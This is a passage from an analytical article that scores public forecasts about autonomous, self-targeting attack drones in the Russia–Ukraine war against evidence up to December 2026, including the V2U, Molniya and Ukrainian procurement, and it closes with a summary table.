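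It has good evidence that the narrow functions were unreliable. In one video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Two months earlier, CSIS had reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre, so either the products differed greatly or some of its interviewees overstated the range.

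The computing argument is weaker, because the data cloud is used for training, not for inference on the drone. The same paper describes a Russian drone with a Jetson module that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. Judging by its coloured wings, 3-kilogram warhead and range, this was the V2U. Ukraine's Arms Monitor says the V2U was first observed in use in February 2025, and Ukrainian military intelligence published a description on 9 June, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

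The paper also reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day. If all of them had picked their own targets, self-targeting would already have passed any reasonable threshold for combat testing. But V2Us still had modems that summer, so operators may have directed many of them. Even 50 a day was also a small number for this war, less than 1 percent of the roughly 5,500 drones of all kinds that Ukraine alone built each day in 2024.

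The institute was therefore right about scale, and its forecast was more cautious than the title suggests. It expected that armies might begin with narrow tasks, such as attacking certain types of target, and that AI drones would not replace piloted ones in the following months. The Molniya drones that Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia a year later were trained to recognise petrol-station equipment, which fits the first expectation well.

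The Kyiv Independent made a less careful forecast in October 2025, writing that full autonomy was "well out of reach" for Ukraine's drones and likely to remain so. It named the limits of the computer a small drone can carry as a major barrier. It did not mention the V2U, which had been publicly known for four months. That same month, the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* described a newly captured Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals and could reportedly find and attack targets by itself.

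It would be unfair to judge the article by everything investigators learned later, because V2Us without modems were only just turning up and Bondar did not publish the CSIS assessment of them until April 2026. Bondar had told the Kyiv Independent that in the near future AI would mainly support people rather than replace them. Other experts were still unconvinced in early 2026, when Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing" on both sides.

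The Kyiv Independent's forecast was probably wrong about self-targeting against a few kinds of object, which Russia seems to have been close to or already doing when the article appeared. The forecast still looked right 14 months later for Ukrainian drones in mass use. Its reasoning was the weakest part, because a 10-inch drone that can lift a warhead of two or three kilograms can also lift an Orin Nano. The price, the camera and the training data are bigger obstacles. Nvidia's kit costs more than half as much as Vyriy's complete drone.

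### Deadlines at the end of 2026

In October 2025, Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that mass deployment of full autonomy was nowhere in sight, but the BBC reported his claim that thousands of automated systems could be in place by the end of 2026. The two statements are consistent only if he meant different things by "full autonomy" and "automated systems". The BBC had just described both self-guiding interceptors and attack drones that a soldier launches from a smartphone, and it is unclear which of them he was counting. Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC that such a system did not exist yet.

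Azhnyuk's number was easy to reach for terminal guidance, because Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. The public figures for interceptors are much lower. According to The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat 'Shaheds'*, the manufacturer SkyFall said its drones had made thousands of interceptions since November (presumably 2025), dozens of which used elements of AI. There is no sign that Ukraine has thousands of drones that pick their own targets.

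Some developers are deliberately withholding automatic firing because of safety concerns that a better processor would not resolve. DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns whose software detects and tracks people, but the company has left automatic firing switched off in case the guns shoot Ukrainian soldiers. "We can enable it", a company representative told the BBC, once they know when it is safe.

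In June 2026 a representative of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology platform, told Kyodo News that Ukraine would expand its use of autonomous drones by the end of the year. VOI's *Ukraine Expands Use of Autonomous AI Drones Against Russia*, which relays the interview, reports that the drones can take off, fly to an area, search it, identify a target and attack it without a pilot touching the controls. The representative also said that final control stays with a human. Together, these statements describe a mission without a pilot in which a person can still approve or stop the attack. The mission does not count as self-targeting if the attack requires that person's approval.

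The representative gave no numbers, so almost any increase would meet the target. Ukraine has made some progress. It tested drones from seven companies against moving ground targets, and six passed and were recommended for purchase, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). A year earlier, soldiers had complained that AI drones could not reliably hit a moving vehicle. But the summary does not give the pass mark or the hit rates, and a recommendation in September may not put many drones at the front by December.

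### 2027 and later

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, wrote in 2025 that human involvement would be "fully or partially removed" from decisions about attacking targets. The date usually attached to this forecast, 2027, comes from Euromaidan Press's paraphrase, not from the sentence it quotes. The word "partially" makes the forecast easy to meet, and the forecast had come true by 2026 if the V2U or the Molniya chose even some of its targets. The paraphrase also gives a stronger version, that new technology would make massive conventional operations with "totally ruthless" autonomous weapons possible by 2027. Nothing close to such operations had happened by early December 2026.

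In early 2026, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard known as Walrus expected "increasing adoption" of full autonomy within 18 months, or by the second half of 2027. Other developers told Euromaidan Press that fitting a trained model on a drone was quite feasible and that most of them used a Raspberry Pi. Walrus thought the biggest challenge would be the complete control system, which has to interpret the video, keep track of where the drone has been and steer it. More computing power would help with some of these tasks, but developers also have to make the parts work together.

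Poor accuracy could still delay adoption. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in the same article that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, expects the next version of his software to match the best pilots. He says it identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. If that figure is the confidence score he showed on screen beside each vehicle, it doesn't measure how often the software is right, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong identification.

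In April 2026, Ukraine's defence AI chief told AP (2026) that smart weapons could work together on a networked battlefield within three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. He did not expect or want every weapon to act alone, saying "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy". An army could build this network with terminal guidance while people chose all the targets, so its arrival would be little evidence that weapons were choosing their own.

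McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, gives the most useful definition of fully autonomous drones, as drones that select and engage targets without human intervention. McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of them plausible within the next few years. Because "plausible" is weaker than "likely", the forecast would not be proved wrong if this did not happen. Such a battlefield may also be closer than it sounds. At the launch rate reported in 2025, Russia would need at most a week to launch 200 V2Us, so the uncertainty is how many of them actually choose their own targets.

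Russia may also be adding larger drones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* lists the Geran-4, unveiled in 2026, as a machine-vision drone that detects and strikes targets on its own. Investigators would have to examine captured Geran-4s, as they did with the V2U, to confirm this.

GovAI forecasts that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Unlike all of these forecasts, GovAI's is based on a hardware limit. Even if it is right, it would not rule out McAuliffe's scenario, because a drone can choose a target with a small object detector.

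The table scores the main forecasts as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Made in | What "autonomous" covers | Hardware assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator: thousands of systems by August 2025 | August 2023 | Undefined; includes drones with human-picked targets | None stated | Missed, with hundreds delivered |
| US uncrewed fighters: production decision in fiscal 2026, operational by 2030 | April 2024 | Semi-autonomous flight beside crewed jets | None stated | First date met; second open |
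| Brovdi: drones without pilots in as little as six months | About autumn 2024 | Whole mission, telling friend from foe | None stated | Missed |
| Institute for the Study of War: revolution "premature" | June 2025 | Selecting targets and adapting, at scale | Needs heavy computing and a data cloud | Right about scale; computing needs overstated for narrow targets |
| Kyiv Independent: "well out of reach" and likely to stay so | October 2025 | Life-or-death decisions without a pilot | A small drone's computer is too weak | Right so far about Ukrainian mass use; probably wrong about narrow self-targeting |
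| Azhnyuk: possibly thousands of systems by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Unclear: interceptors or whole attack missions | None stated | Met for terminal guidance; no sign of it for self-targeting |
| Zaluzhnyi: humans "fully or partially" out of attack decisions by 2027 | 2025 | Self-targeting, at least in part | None stated | Weak version probably met; strong version open |
| Walrus: increasing adoption within 18 months | Early 2026 | Search, choice of target and strike | None stated; other developers use cheap computers | Open until the second half of 2027 |
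| Ukraine's defence AI chief: networked battlefield in three to five years | April 2026 | Coordinated weapons, not full autonomy | Closely integrated hardware and software | Open until 2029–2031 |
| Brave1: wider use by the end of 2026 | June 2026 | Mission without a pilot, human keeps final control | None stated | Probably met, but no number to check |
| McAuliffe: hundreds to thousands plausible within a few years | September 2026 | Self-targeting | None stated | Open |
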